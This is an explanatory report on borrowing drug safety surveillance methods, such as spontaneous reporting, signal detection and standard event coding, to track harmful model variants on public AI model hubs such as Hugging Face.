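# Drug-Style Safety Surveillance for Public AI Model Hubs

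## Drug safety monitoring and public model hubs

Pharmacovigilance is the monitoring of medicines after approval to detect, assess and prevent harm. Patients, doctors and drug companies report suspected side effects to regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Regulators collect the reports in databases, look for patterns and decide whether a medicine needs a new warning, a restriction or removal from the market.

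A model hub is a public website where anyone can upload and download artificial intelligence (AI) models. The best known, Hugging Face, hosts millions of them. Most are modified copies of other models, and nobody tested these copies for safety after the change. Anyone trying to find out which models cause harm faces roughly the same problem as a drug regulator, because there are too many products to examine individually and only incomplete information about what happens once people use them. Drug regulators have had decades to develop methods for this problem. How well those methods would work on a hub depends on how they work for drugs and on differences between medicines and models that complicate their use.

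### Why regulators keep watching a drug after approval

Companies test new medicines in clinical trials before selling them. Trials can show whether a drug works and which side effects are common, but they are much worse at finding rare harms, mainly because they are small. Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, note that the studies done during a drug's development generally have no more than 3,000 participants. If a drug causes liver failure in one of every 10,000 people who take it, a trial in which 3,000 people take the drug has only about a 26% chance of seeing even one case. If such a trial finds no cases, it rules out only rates above about one in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence.

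Trials also tend to exclude people with other illnesses, people who take other medicines, and the very young and very old, all of whom may later be prescribed the drug. Trials can also end before some harms appear, since these come to light only after many years of use. The first GLP-1 drug was approved in 2005, but the FDA (2026) announced in November that makers of all drugs in the class, which includes Ozempic and Wegovy, must add a warning about a possible link to a rare eye condition that can cause permanent vision loss.

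### One report, from patient to warning

Fezolinetant, which Astellas sells in the United States as Veozah, is a tablet for menopausal hot flashes. The FDA approved it in May 2023 after trials in more than 3,000 patients, according to ConsultantLive's *FDA warns of liver injury risk from fezolinetant for hot flashes*. Some trial participants had shown raised liver enzymes, so the original prescribing information called for blood tests. In May 2024 alone, US pharmacies dispensed the drug to an estimated 28,700 patients, about nine times as many as the trials had enrolled.

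The FDA (2024) described a patient who had normal liver tests before starting the tablets. Within 40 days, the patient had fatigue, nausea, itching, dark urine and yellowing skin. One liver enzyme had risen to more than ten times its normal level, and bilirubin, the pigment that causes jaundice, to more than three times. The prescriber ordered an ultrasound scan and blood tests for viral hepatitis but found no other explanation. After the patient stopped taking the drug, the symptoms faded and the blood values returned to normal.

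The case then reached the FDA's database as a spontaneous report, meaning an unsolicited report that a product may have caused harm. The agency did not name the reporter, though the clinical detail suggests that a doctor was involved. FDA staff reviewed the evidence and concluded that the drug had injured this patient's liver. On September 12, 2024, the agency announced a new warning, more frequent blood tests and an instruction to stop the drug at the first sign of liver trouble. On December 16, it raised this to a boxed warning, its most prominent kind.

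European regulators conducted a similar review of several serious cases. *Veoza (fezolinetant)*, a letter to doctors that Astellas Pharma agreed with the European Medicines Agency (EMA), added liver injury to the list of side effects with the frequency "not known" because it could not be calculated from the available data.

This example shows spontaneous reports in a favorable light. The injury came on quickly, a test before treatment was normal, a doctor had excluded the obvious alternatives, and the patient recovered after stopping treatment. The trials had already given the FDA reason to worry about the liver. So one report was enough for the September warning, and the FDA's published reasoning includes no statistical comparison. Many reports contain much less information, and regulators have to examine them in bulk.

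### Databases and signals

Three collections hold most of the reports that researchers use.

- The FDA's Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) took over the data of the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS), the name most published research still uses, on March 11, 2026, according to FDA's *New safety information or potential signals*.
- EudraVigilance, which the EMA runs for the European Economic Area, holds nearly 17.9 million separate cases, by the count in the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026).
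- VigiBase, the global database of the World Health Organization (WHO), contained over 40 million reports at the end of 2024, according to its resource profile, *VigiBase*.

The FDA's AEMS is meant to replace seven separate databases covering drugs, vaccines, medical devices, food and tobacco, which together took in about 6 million reports a year. The FDA also now publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly.

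Regulators search these databases for signals. A signal is evidence of a possible new link between a product and a harm, or of a new aspect of a known link, that is strong enough to investigate but does not prove cause. The fezolinetant report provided evidence of a new aspect, because raised liver enzymes were already a known effect but serious liver injury was not. A signal can come from a single striking case or from counting reports. The counting method, disproportionality analysis, checks whether a harm makes up a larger share of one product's reports than of other products' reports. For example, an analyst would look for an explanation if liver injury accounted for 4% of the reports about one drug and 1% of the reports about all the others.

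A disproportionate number of reports may have a mundane explanation, so the review *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* distinguishes a "signal of disproportionate reporting", which is only a calculated result, from an actual safety signal. Before treating the first as the second, somebody has to check whether the link is already known and read the underlying reports to see whether they make medical sense. The review criticizes the growing number of published papers that skip this step and present the raw ratio as if it measured risk.

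Spontaneous reports of drug harms cannot measure risk because of how they are collected. Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty (2026), in *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining*, list the main gaps: many harms go unreported, there is no proper comparison group, and the databases hold little information on how many people took each drug. Without that information, a thousand reports could mean that a drug is dangerous or just that many people take it.

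The EMA's figures show that most of this work is deciding what to ignore. In 2025 EudraVigilance received nearly 1.8 million reports about medicines already on the market. EMA staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail, and the agency's risk committee assessed 60 confirmed ones. Each count is not simply a subset of the one before, because member states contributed 27 of the 60 confirmed signals and some potential signals came from the scientific literature.

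### Hubs, open weights and variants

The AI models shared on hubs consist mainly of weights, which are numbers (often billions of them) that the developer sets during training and that determine what the model produces from a given input. A developer who releases open weights publishes them as a file that anyone can download, run on their own computer and change. A company that offers a model only through its own website keeps the weights, can see how people use the model, and can repair it or switch it off for everyone at once.

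A base model is the original model from which others are made. A variant is a model that someone has made from another and uploaded separately, and a family is a base model and all its descendants. People make variants for ordinary reasons, such as to get better answers in Finnish, imitate a drawing style, or fit a large model onto a laptop.

A variant can behave less safely than its parent because safe behavior comes largely from training and depends on the same weights as the model's other behavior. Suppose a developer trains a chat model to refuse requests for malicious software, and someone downloads it and trains it further on legal documents. The documents contain no examples of refusals, and adjusting the weights to suit legal prose may also weaken the model's refusals, without the person intending or noticing it. The new upload may also carry over the original's safety documentation,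 which describes tests the developer ran on different weights.

Other kinds of modification raise the same problem. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, so the result can behave in ways that tests of the parents would not reveal. Compression stores the weights less precisely to save memory, which usually changes behavior only a little, but not always. An add-on is a small file that people load with a base model, and its safety depends on which model they load it with. Some people deliberately remove a model's refusals and advertise the result. A variant may also be safer than its parent. The parent's record is therefore a weak guide to a variant's safety until someone checks the variant.

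### From drugs to medical AI

The idea of treating algorithms somewhat like drugs came from medicine. Peter Embí, a physician and informatics researcher who then headed the Regenstrief Institute in Indianapolis, coined the word "algorithmovigilance" for this idea and set it out in a 2021 commentary in JAMA Network Open. The Regenstrief Institute's *Eliminating bias from healthcare AI critical to improve health equity* (2021) gives his definition as the scientific methods and activities for evaluating, monitoring, understanding and preventing the adverse effects of algorithms in healthcare. Embí was responding to a study by IBM scientists on reducing bias in algorithms that predict postpartum depression. He argued that an algorithm's performance changes with the data it receives, the setting and the people who use it, so a tool that helped patients where its developers tested it could harm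 patients elsewhere.

At a conference panel reported in Healthcare Innovation's *Does healthcare need an algorithmovigilance movement*, Embí said that even late-stage drug trials with thousands of people miss some adverse effects, and that health systems should expect the same of algorithms. Embí (2024) presented algorithmovigilance to the federal committee that advises the US government on health information technology.

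Balendran and colleagues made the analogy more concrete by taking five practices from pharmacovigilance and proposing a counterpart to each for AI in healthcare.

| Practice | For drugs | For medical AI, as Balendran and colleagues propose |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation after approval | Safety studies in larger and more varied populations, with periodic updates | Tests on data from other hospitals, later dates and other clinical settings; studies of the effect on staff and patients |
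| Case reporting | Patients, health workers and companies report suspected reactions | Anyone in contact with the system reports errors, with the model version, hardware, software and sequence of events |
| Data standardization | A common report format and a shared dictionary of medical terms | A common vocabulary for data, model specifications and test results |
| Causality assessment | Doctors stop the drug, or give it again, and grade the link from "certain" to "unlikely" | Investigators reproduce the error and test which component caused it; developers may retrain the model |
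| Telling people about harms | Product information lists side effects by seriousness and frequency | Similar documents for clinicians and patients, plus a searchable database of known harms |

Most of this makes sense for a hub as well, and case reporting may even be easier there. Balendran and colleagues point to GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults in it, as a model for reports that contain no sensitive data, and hubs already work in much the same way. But they assume a hospital setting, with a known developer, trained staff who notice when something goes wrong, and a regulator who has approved the product. They also observe that current rules mainly allow approval of "locked" systems, which do not change after approval. On a hub, anyone can publish an altered version of a model within hours of its release.

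The list of five practices also omits disproportionality analysis, which helps drug regulators choose which few of their millions of reports to investigate. Nobody appears to have applied it to a model hub, either in a working system or in a published experiment. One likely reason is that the method needs a large collection of reports that each link an identifiable product to a standard code for the harm, and no hub is known to publish such a collection. Public databases of AI incidents exist, and Balendran and colleagues cite a count of 10,196 incidents and hazards since 2014, but an incident record is of little use for this purpose unless it identifies the exact model variant involved. Any claim about how well the method would work on a hub is therefore an extrapolation from its use with drugs.

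### Where a model differs from a drug

For an investigator, the most helpful difference between models and drugs is that anyone can copy a model exactly and run it again. A doctor who suspects a drug can stop it and see whether the patient recovers. Giving the drug again would be more informative, but it would put the patient at risk a second time. A tester with the same weights, input, settings and random seed can reproduce a model's output repeatedly, apart from small numerical differences between computers, without having to put anyone at risk. The tester can then give the same input to the base model. If the base model refuses and the variant complies, the modification is the likely cause. Medicine has no equally direct comparison, and a hub that used this one well could learn from reports that contain too little information for a drug regulator to pursue.

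Checking a report by rerunning the model requires the report to include the input and the settings. Rerunning also shows only what the model produces. Establishing whether the output led somebody to hurt themselves or lose money requires evidence about the people involved, and is as hard as it is in medicine.

Exact copying also makes withdrawal, a drug regulator's strongest measure, less effective for models. The supply of a medicine runs out after a company withdraws it, but people who downloaded a model still have it after a hub removes it, and any of them can upload it again under another name.

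Uploaders need no approval to publish a variant. They open an account and upload a file, with no trials beforehand and usually no company behind it that has a duty to report harm. Surveillance of medicines catches harms that trials missed, but for most variants on a hub it would be the only safety check, so it would have to catch common harms as well as rare ones. That is a reason to test models directly as well as wait for reports.

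The lack of approval also makes it hard to define a "new" harm. European drug regulators decide whether a side effect is new by checking the official product information, which lists known side effects. Most variants have no comparable document, so by that standard every harm they cause would be new. It would probably be better to compare a variant's behavior with that of its base model, because this would direct attention to what the modification changed.

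The last difference, that some variants are harmful by design, is the hardest to fit into the drug framework. A regulator approves a medicine because it does some good, and treats harm as an unwanted side effect. On a hub, some people upload image models built to produce sexual pictures of a particular real person, or chat models advertised as never refusing. Users of such a model have no reason to complain, since it does what they wanted. The person it injures may never have heard of it, whereas the fezolinetant patient knew which tablet to suspect. A system that ranked models by reports of harm could easily rank an abusive one low. A hub rarely needs statistics to find these models, because the uploader's description often reveals their purpose and a short test can confirm it. Purpose is not always clear-cut, though, because security researchers also have uses for a model that never refuses,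 and the same file may serve them and a fraudster equally well.

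## Identifying uploaded models and grouping them into families

Before anyone can count reports about a model, they have to decide which uploads to treat as the same product. Treating every upload as a separate product scatters reports of a shared fault across hundreds of uploads, with too few on each to attract attention, but grouping all related uploads together can hide a dangerous one among harmless ones. Drug regulators handle the same problem by identifying each product at several levels at once.

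### Product levels for drugs and for models

A medicine's substance is its active chemical, such as fezolinetant. A brand is one company's product containing that substance, with its own dose and inactive ingredients, and a batch is the quantity made in one production run. Most side effects come from the substance, so analysts usually pool reports about it across brands. An allergy to a coloring agent is a problem with the brand, while contamination is a problem with the batch. In early 2008, American patients had severe and sometimes fatal reactions to the blood thinner heparin. Investigators traced the reactions to batches containing a cheaper chemical that routine quality tests could not distinguish from heparin.

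Models have roughly matching levels.

| Drug level | Nearest model level | Harms that belong there |
|---|---|---|
| Substance | Family | Faults that variants inherit from the base model, such as dangerous knowledge from its training data |
| Brand | Variant | Faults that the modification introduced, such as refusals lost in further training |
| Batch | File version | Faults in one particular file, such as malicious code or a corrupted upload |

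The parallel between a drug substance and a model family is the weakest one, because two brands of a drug contain the same molecule, whereas two variants in a family have different weights. In that respect, a family is more like a class of related drugs, such as the GLP-1 drugs whose makers all had to add the same eye warning. Harm from one variant is a good reason to test the others in its family, but it does not establish that they share the fault.

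A model's address on the hub, such as deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017, consists of an account name and a model name. It leads to a folder whose files the owner can replace at any time, so a report that gives only the address could refer to weights that are no longer there. In late October 2026, Hugging Face's *Models* page listed 30 trending models, and the owners had updated eight of them within the previous 24 hours, though some of those updates may have changed only the description. A folder can also hold several compressed copies of one model at different levels of precision. An exact identification therefore needs the address, the file name and the code that the hub assigns to each saved change.

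### How many models there are, and which ones people download

The number of public models on Hugging Face rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the company's mid-year report. That is a net gain of about 2,500 models a day. By late October, the counter on the hub's own page showed 3,192,960. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Hugging Face报告* (2026) that software identifying itself as an AI agent created about one in seven new repositories in September, a count that includes datasets and apps as well as models.

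People download very few of these models. The best evidence is *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of the hub's download logs from June 2020 to August 2025. Longpre and colleagues had to clean the data first. The public counter records requests for certain files, such as a model's configuration file, and includes automated and repeated requests (Friedman, *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*). A company whose servers fetch the same model every time they restart can add thousands of downloads.

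Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download per user per day and dropped every model with fewer than 200 downloads in total. This left 851,000 of the 1.88 million models then on the hub, and those 851,000 accounted for 97.6% of all downloads. The team then took the 200 most downloaded models in each of 265 weeks. Many models appeared in week after week, so the combined list contained only 2,875, or about 0.15% of the hub, yet these made up 49.6% of downloads. (Hugging Face (2026), in its spring report, credits the same share to just 200 models, apparently by confusing the weekly lists with the combined one.)

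For some analyses, Longpre and colleagues also excluded downloads made more than a year after a model's creation. Software that nobody has updated keeps downloading old models. For example, vLLM, a program for running language models, automatically fetches Meta's old OPT-125M model for its routine tests. Without this filter, a ranking by downloads poorly reflects what people are using. The AI Wire reports that none of the 25 most downloaded models was published in 2026 and 13 dated from 2022. One small model used for searching text had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months.

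The mid-2026 analysis found downloads even more concentrated, with 1.5% of models accounting for 99.2% of downloads and 85.6% of models having fewer than 200. The hub's growth cannot account for the difference. Even if none of the models added since the earlier study had been downloaded, the earlier study's 851,000 models would be 29% of the 2.96 million, about twice the 14.4% that had 200 or more downloads in the newer analysis. The two studies probably counted downloads differently, so a surveillance system should set its own counting rule before basing decisions on downloads.

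By either set of figures, the job looks more manageable than examining three million models. A modest team with automated tests could examine 2,875. The team would still miss models that do serious harm with few downloads, such as one made to produce sexual images of a particular person. Downloads are also a poor measure of use.

### What uploaders declare about parentage

Hugging Face relies on uploaders to say where a model came from. Each model can have a model card, a page describing what it does, how its developer made it and what its risks are. In the card's header, the uploader can name a parent model and the type of relation: further training (which the hub calls a finetune), compression, an add-on or a merge. For example, the table of models that accompanies *Charting and Navigating Hugging Face's Model Atlas*, by Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), lists Alibaba's QwQ-32B as a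 finetune of Qwen2.5-32B.

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, collected these declarations for 1.86 million models and joined them into family trees. The family of IBM's Granite 3.1, a small example, had 147 members. IBM's base model had 18 children, five made by finetuning and 13 by compression. Only two of the 18, both finetunes, had children of their own, but the tree still reached five generations. Some lines of descent elsewhere on the hub were nearly 40 generations deep.

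Errors in declared parentage accumulate over long lines of descent. If each declared link had a 95% chance of being right, a chain of five links would be entirely right 77% of the time and a chain of 38 links only 14% of the time. These errors are a bigger problem for working out which modification introduced a fault than for identifying the family, since an uploader who names the wrong parent may well name another model descended from the same base.

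Laufer and colleagues found that derived models had less documentation than their parents, with a parent's card on average about twice as long as its child's. About 30% of derived models had cards containing the phrase "automatically generated" or "generated automatically", which suggests that software wrote at least part of the card. A third of all models had no card, and these were mostly models with no declared relatives, because uploaders declare relatives in the card's header. The models with the least documentation are therefore also the hardest to place in a family.

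In 15% of 320,065 parent-child pairs, the child had a different licence from its parent, usually a less restrictive one. The licence for Google's Gemma models prohibits uses such as producing pornography, and requires anyone who distributes a modified copy to include the licence. When a child of a Gemma model had a different licence, it was most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which restricts how people use the model. Someone who read only the child's page would not learn about the restrictions. An uploader who wants to escape a parent's terms also has a motive for not naming the parent.

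These trees contain only declared links, as Laufer and colleagues acknowledge. They also measured family resemblance by comparing models' tags and descriptions, and found that two finetunes of the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. Their data don't show whether siblings also behave alike, so this result is not enough to justify comparing a variant with its siblings when looking for unusual behavior.

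Even with good declarations, the size of a family depends on who defines it. In March 2026 Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen models, or more than 200,000 if it included every model with a Qwen tag. By August its count was 151,448, while Alibaba claimed over 300,000, a gap noted in The Next Web's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*. The Qwen name also covers a whole product line, and a table hosted on the hub, *hf derivatives monthly*, attributes 134,553 variants to 271 different Qwen models. Laufer and colleagues treat even two sizes of the same Qwen release as separate families, because the developer trained each size separately. This narrower definition seems better for surveillance. Two models that share a brand name but no weights may have similar faults, since the developer probably used similar training data, but this needs to be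 tested.

### Recovering missing and false parentage

The check that takes the least computation uses a hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Identical files have the same hash, and in practice different files never do. A hub that keeps the hashes of models it has removed can therefore recognize an exact copy immediately, even under a new name. But changing a single weight changes the hash, so hashing the whole file cannot link a finetune to its parent. Hashing each layer separately works somewhat better, because some kinds of further training leave many layers unchanged.

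For other variants a program has to compare the weights themselves. Developers start training from random numbers, so two models trained separately have unrelated weights even if they share a design. Further training usually moves the weights only a little. A simple measure of the distance between models A and B, whose weights are the lists of numbers *a* and *b*, is

distance = ‖*a* − *b*‖ / ‖*a*‖

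where ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of squares. An exact copy has a distance of 0, and a lightly trained variant has a distance close to 0. Two unrelated models with weights of similar size, scattered evenly around zero, have a distance of about √2, or 1.4. Compression rounds the weights, so the program first has to convert them back to ordinary numbers, after which a compressed copy should also be close to its parent.

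A distance between models needs a cutoff, and *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a principled way to set one. The order of the units in a model's layer is arbitrary, because shuffling them and moving their connections with them doesn't change the model's behavior. If two models were trained separately, the 500th unit in one has no reason to resemble the 500th unit in the other, so the original order should match no better than a shuffled one, whereas it should match much better if one model descends from the other. A tester can shuffle one model 99 times and count how many shuffled versions match the other model at least as well as the original did. If the models are unrelated, the chance that none will is at most 1 in 100. Zhu and colleagues applied tests of this kind to all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every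 related pair.

That is an excellent result on a small set of models, but it does not establish an error rate for a hub with three million. Somebody who wanted to hide a model's origin could defeat the basic test by shuffling the model's units before uploading it. Zhu and colleagues also devised a version that withstands shuffling by first matching units according to how they respond to inputs, but it does not give an exact probability.

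Three million models form about 4.5 trillion pairs, so a hub would have to narrow the search, for instance by comparing each upload only with base models of the same design. It would also have to work out which of two related models came first. Upload dates help, and so does the finding by Laufer and colleagues that compressed copies and add-ons rarely have descendants.

The biggest gap is add-ons, which contain only the adjustments to a base model and so have no inherited weights to compare. Of the 134,553 Qwen variants in *hf derivatives monthly*, 94,320 (70%) are add-ons. An add-on's dimensions rule out base models that it does not fit, but several may remain, especially among variants of one base. For most of the Qwen variants, then, a hub would still depend largely on what the uploader declared. It could refuse to publish an add-on without a named base model, and load the two together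 to confirm that they work.

Comparing weights can also miss influence that comes through training data. DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by training a Qwen model on text written by its R1 model. The weights descend from Qwen, but any unsafe behavior could have come from R1. A hub could record this as a separate kind of link when the developer discloses it.

People can identify and group the most popular models by hand. Longpre and colleagues paid trained annotators $25 an hour to fill in details that the hub's metadata often lacked for their 2,875 models, including which models each one came from. They reviewed the annotations regularly to keep accuracy above 90%, though this figure covers all the details, not just parentage. A sensible system would hash every model, compare weights automatically where they are available, and have people check the most downloaded models and any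 model with a serious report against it.

### Merged models

A merged model has several parents because its maker combined their weights. In the simplest method, each weight in the new model is a weighted average of the corresponding weights in the parents:

*m* = λ*a* + (1 − λ)*b*

With λ = 0.6, parent A contributes 60% and parent B 40% to every weight, so no part of the merged model comes from just one parent. Averaging usually works only if the parents descend from the same base model, because the units of unrelated models do not line up. The family of a merged model is therefore often clear even when its immediate parents are not. Other merging methods stack layers from different models and can more easily combine models from different families.

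Laufer and colleagues found merges much rarer than other modifications and excluded them when measuring family resemblance. They warn that if merging becomes common, nearly every model on the hub could be connected in a single network. A system that defined a family as any group of connected models would then put nearly all of them in one family, which would be useless for surveillance. Defining a family as a base model and its descendants avoids this. A merge of models from two families belongs to both, and a report about it counts once in each family but only once in the hub total.

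A merged model's behavior need not follow the proportions of the mixture, so a parent that contributed 10% of each weight could be responsible for most of a fault. Running the parents separately on the same input would therefore be more informative than dividing the report between them according to λ. Any official count should at least include merges. The merge column in *hf derivatives monthly* is zero for every organization, so a system built on that table would probably overlook them.

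### Monitoring variants, families or both

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 is an example of why neither level is enough. In late October 2026, the trending list on Hugging Face included the original and three other uploads that seemed, from their names, to be variants of it.

| Upload | Apparent change | Downloads |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-ai (original) | None | 117,000 |
| ISTA-DASLab | Compressed | 1,380,000 |
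| orcarouter | Refusals removed, compressed | 27,100 |
| dealignai | Refusals removed, stored at lower precision | 9,150 |

The original accounts for under 8% of these downloads and the compressed copy for 90%, so a system that monitored only official releases would miss most of them. This is not unusual, because volunteers and outside companies do most of the compressing. The AI Wire reports 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, a file format popular for running models on personal computers, and Qwen published only 54 of them.

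Suppose the original has a fault that all three variants inherit, and that the fault leads to one report per 100,000 downloads (an invented rate). The hub would expect about 14 reports about the compressed copy, one about the original, and probably none about the other two variants. Someone looking at each upload separately might blame the compression. Counting the family together gives 15 reports and points towards a shared cause.

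Suppose users report that a model helped with malicious software once per 10,000 downloads of the original and the compressed copy, but 20 times as often for the two uploads without refusals. The family would receive about 222 reports, 45% more than the 153 expected if all four behaved alike. Someone looking only at the family total could easily mistake that increase for the effect of a burst of publicity and miss the two models responsible.

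Analysts should record each report at the most specific level available, ideally the file version, and count it at every level above as well. They can add up the reports for variants to get a family total, but they cannot split a family total if nobody recorded the variants. A report that names only the family should still count towards that family's total. A model with no known parent can start as its own family and move if a later comparison finds its relatives. The hub should keep a record of the move because it changes past totals.

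Grouping variants by how their makers changed them would also be useful. The two DeepSeek uploads with refusals removed may have more in common with similar versions of other models than with the compressed copy in their own family. Such versions can be very popular. The same trending list included a variant of Qwen3.8-27B with "Uncensored" in its name, which had 1.73 million downloads, against 7.52 million for the original. If a method of removing refusals also damaged models in some unexpected way, reports of the damage would be spread across many families, and only a count by method would bring them together.

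## Designing the report and the reporting database

A hub can count reports by variant and by family only if the people reporting identify the file they used, and few existing forms ask for it. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 forms that AI developers, security agencies and incident databases use to collect reports of AI problems. Most collect only the model's name or leave further details to an open text box. A hub would therefore need its own report form, and could borrow much of it from drug regulators.

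### The minimum report

Drug regulators accept a report as valid if it has four elements: an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, a suspected product and a suspected reaction. These requirements are easy to meet, because the patient's age or sex is enough to indicate that a real person was involved, and nobody has to prove that the drug caused the reaction. Reports with only these elements are hard to investigate, so regulators also ask for the details that Balendran and colleagues list, including the dose, batch number, reason for taking the drug and any other medicines. Each of these details has a reasonable counterpart for a model.

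| Drug report | Model report |
|---|---|
| Reporter | Someone the hub can contact, whose name it does not publish |
| Patient | The person harmed or, if there is none, the occasion on which the model produced the output |
| Product and batch | Hub address, file name and the code for the saved change, with the same details for any add-on |
| Reaction | The harmful output and, separately, any harm that followed |
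| Dose | Settings, including the random seed |
| Other medicines | Surrounding software, such as the program running the model, hidden instructions, connected tools and filters |
| Reason for taking the drug | What the user was trying to do |
| Test results | The exact input and a saved copy of the output |

The patient is the hardest element of a drug safety report to carry over, because a model's behavior can be worth reporting before it has harmed anyone. For example, a user might discover that a model writes working ransomware on request. Safety engineers call this potential for harm a hazard, and call an event that has already done harm an incident. Longpre and colleagues' FLARE-AI form first asks which of the two the reporter has found. A hub should accept both but count them separately, because one researcher with a script can produce a thousand hazard reports in an afternoon.

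The report form should not require the model's file name, because a woman who finds a fake sexual picture of herself online may not know which model produced it. The hub should accept her report and take responsibility for identifying the model. Some image programs write the model's name and settings into the picture file, but many websites remove this information.

Settings matter because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random. The temperature setting controls how random the choices are, and the seed is the number the program uses to generate them. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a question 2% of the time. A tester who asks the question 20 times without the original seed has only a 33% chance of seeing the dangerous answer, and would need about 150 attempts for a 95% chance. With the original seed, settings and software, one attempt may be enough.

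The software running a model can cause a reported problem, even when the model itself is sound. A model file does nothing until a program loads it, and that program may add hidden instructions, a web search or a filter that blocks some outputs. Bad medical advice, for example, could come from a web page the search found. The program can also format conversations differently from the model's training data, which can make the model behave badly.

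Few users know all these details, but the program running the model has the file and the settings. A report button in that program could attach the details automatically if the user agrees. This may be the biggest improvement a hub could make on the drug report, since patients and doctors usually have to find and copy out a batch number themselves. The button would not help people who use a hub model through someone else's website, because only the website's operator knows which file is running. The operator would have to supply the details.

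The rest of the form should be short. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts at 32 organizations and found that people who report flaws want simple forms, while people who receive reports want detail. The forms they surveyed range from seven fields (OpenAI's security form, run through the company Bugcrowd) to 53 (a form from the US research organization MITRE). FLARE-AI has up to 30 fields, but people see only those relevant to their case. Six are required: reporter, system, type of flaw, description, impact and time.

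FLARE-AI is an obvious starting point because Hugging Face helped to develop it and one of its lead authors works there, but it would need changes. In Longpre and colleagues' sample report, the version field contains "GPT-3.5-Turbo", but the description is about extracting weights from two other OpenAI models, ada and babbage. Anyone counting reports by the version field would miss both. On a hub, reporters should choose the model from a list or have software fill in the field. Longpre and colleagues also leave flaws that pass from one model to another through further training to future work, and these would be a large share of the total on a hub.

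If a model produces sexual images of children, even possessing copies as evidence may be a crime. FLARE-AI screens for this material at the start, blocks such reports and directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities, but few of the surveyed forms offer any guidance. A hub that hosts image models would need a similar check.

### Event terms

One patient writes "felt queasy", another "sick to my stomach", and a doctor writes "nausea". Someone has to give all three the same code before they can be counted together. Drug regulators use the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA) for this. It is available in many languages, so a Japanese report and a Finnish one can be coded to the same event term. MedDRA has five levels, and the table shows where queasiness belongs in them, alongside an invented equivalent for an AI model.

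| MedDRA level | Drug example | Possible model example |
|---|---|---|
| System organ class | Gastrointestinal disorders | Help with crime |
| High-level group term | Gastrointestinal signs and symptoms | Computer crime |
| High-level term | Nausea and vomiting symptoms | Malicious software |
| Preferred term | Nausea | Writes working ransomware |
| Lowest-level term | Feeling queasy | Wrote a program that locks files for money |

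A coder picks the lowest-level term closest to the reporter's words. Each lowest-level term maps to a single preferred term, the level at which analysts usually count reports. They can move up a level if the preferred terms have too few reports. A preferred term may belong to more than one of the 27 system organ classes, but one is always primary, so that totals by class don't count it twice. Influenza, for example, has infections as its primary class but is also listed under respiratory disorders.

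MedDRA also comes with ready-made searches that gather related terms from different branches. The fezolinetant patient had both jaundice and raised liver enzymes. MedDRA classes jaundice as a liver disorder but puts raised enzymes in a separate branch for test results, so an analyst who searched only one branch could miss much of the evidence about a drug's effect on the liver.

The level of detail in the coding terms affects what analysts can find. Suppose 12 people report that a model wrote ransomware for them. If coders spread the reports across four narrow terms, each term has about three reports and may attract no attention. But if they code all 12 as "misuse", the reports are hard to find among thousands of others. A hierarchy of terms lets analysts try several levels without recoding the reports.

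Existing AI schemes are much less detailed. The closest to an international standard comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) narrows 88 possible criteria from four existing schemes to 29. Only seven are mandatory: title, description, supporting material, information about the submitter, how the AI system was involved, severity, and type of harm.

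The framework's list of harms has seven types, such as "physical", "psychological" and "economic/property", plus "other". Unlike MedDRA's top-level categories, these have no more specific terms beneath them. Ransomware and a chatbot's bad investment advice could both count as economic harm, though they have different causes and would need different tests. The model's name and version share one optional text box, and the steps to reproduce the incident are also optional. Perset and colleagues allow organizations that adopt the framework to make more criteria mandatory, so a hub could easily require the version, but adding more specific categories of harm would take much more work.

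Other taxonomies divide harms somewhat more finely. FLARE-AI uses one from AIAAIC, a repository of AI incidents and controversies, which has a second level of categories. For example, "psychological" harm includes "harassment/abuse/intimidation". The AI Incident Database uses two taxonomies, one with 70 criteria and one with 18, but most of these criteria describe aspects of an incident other than the type of harm, such as its location or the technology involved. Longpre and colleagues found that information collected under one scheme is hard to translate into another.

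A bigger gap for a hub is that most of these lists describe what happened to people, while an investigator also needs to know what the model did. Someone who lost money may have followed invented financial advice, run faulty code or fallen for a scam message that a model wrote. Medical device regulators use separate codes for the device's problem and the patient's injury. A hub could likewise use one code for the model's behavior and another for its consequence, if any. The behavior code would probably be more useful at first, because a tester can check the behavior directly.

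Some evidence suggests that people can apply device codes consistently. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, had two researchers independently sort safety notices into an international list of 27 broad device problems. Their kappa was 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Finer terms would be harder to apply, and the two researchers were specialists reading manufacturers' notices, whereas a hub would get hurried descriptions from strangers. The hub could have a language model propose codes and people check a sample, as long as it kept the original wording so that it could correct mistakes later.

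### Existing incident databases

Three public databases already collect AI incidents, but none could serve as the reporting database for a hub.

| Database | Size | Main source | Identification of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Entry numbers up to 1,618 by the end of July 2026 | News reports that volunteers and editors submit | Developer and deployer |
| OECD monitor | About 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026 | News articles, which software collects | No standard field |
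| AIAAIC | Entry numbers up to at least 1,724 by January 2025 | Independent researchers and public submissions | System name |

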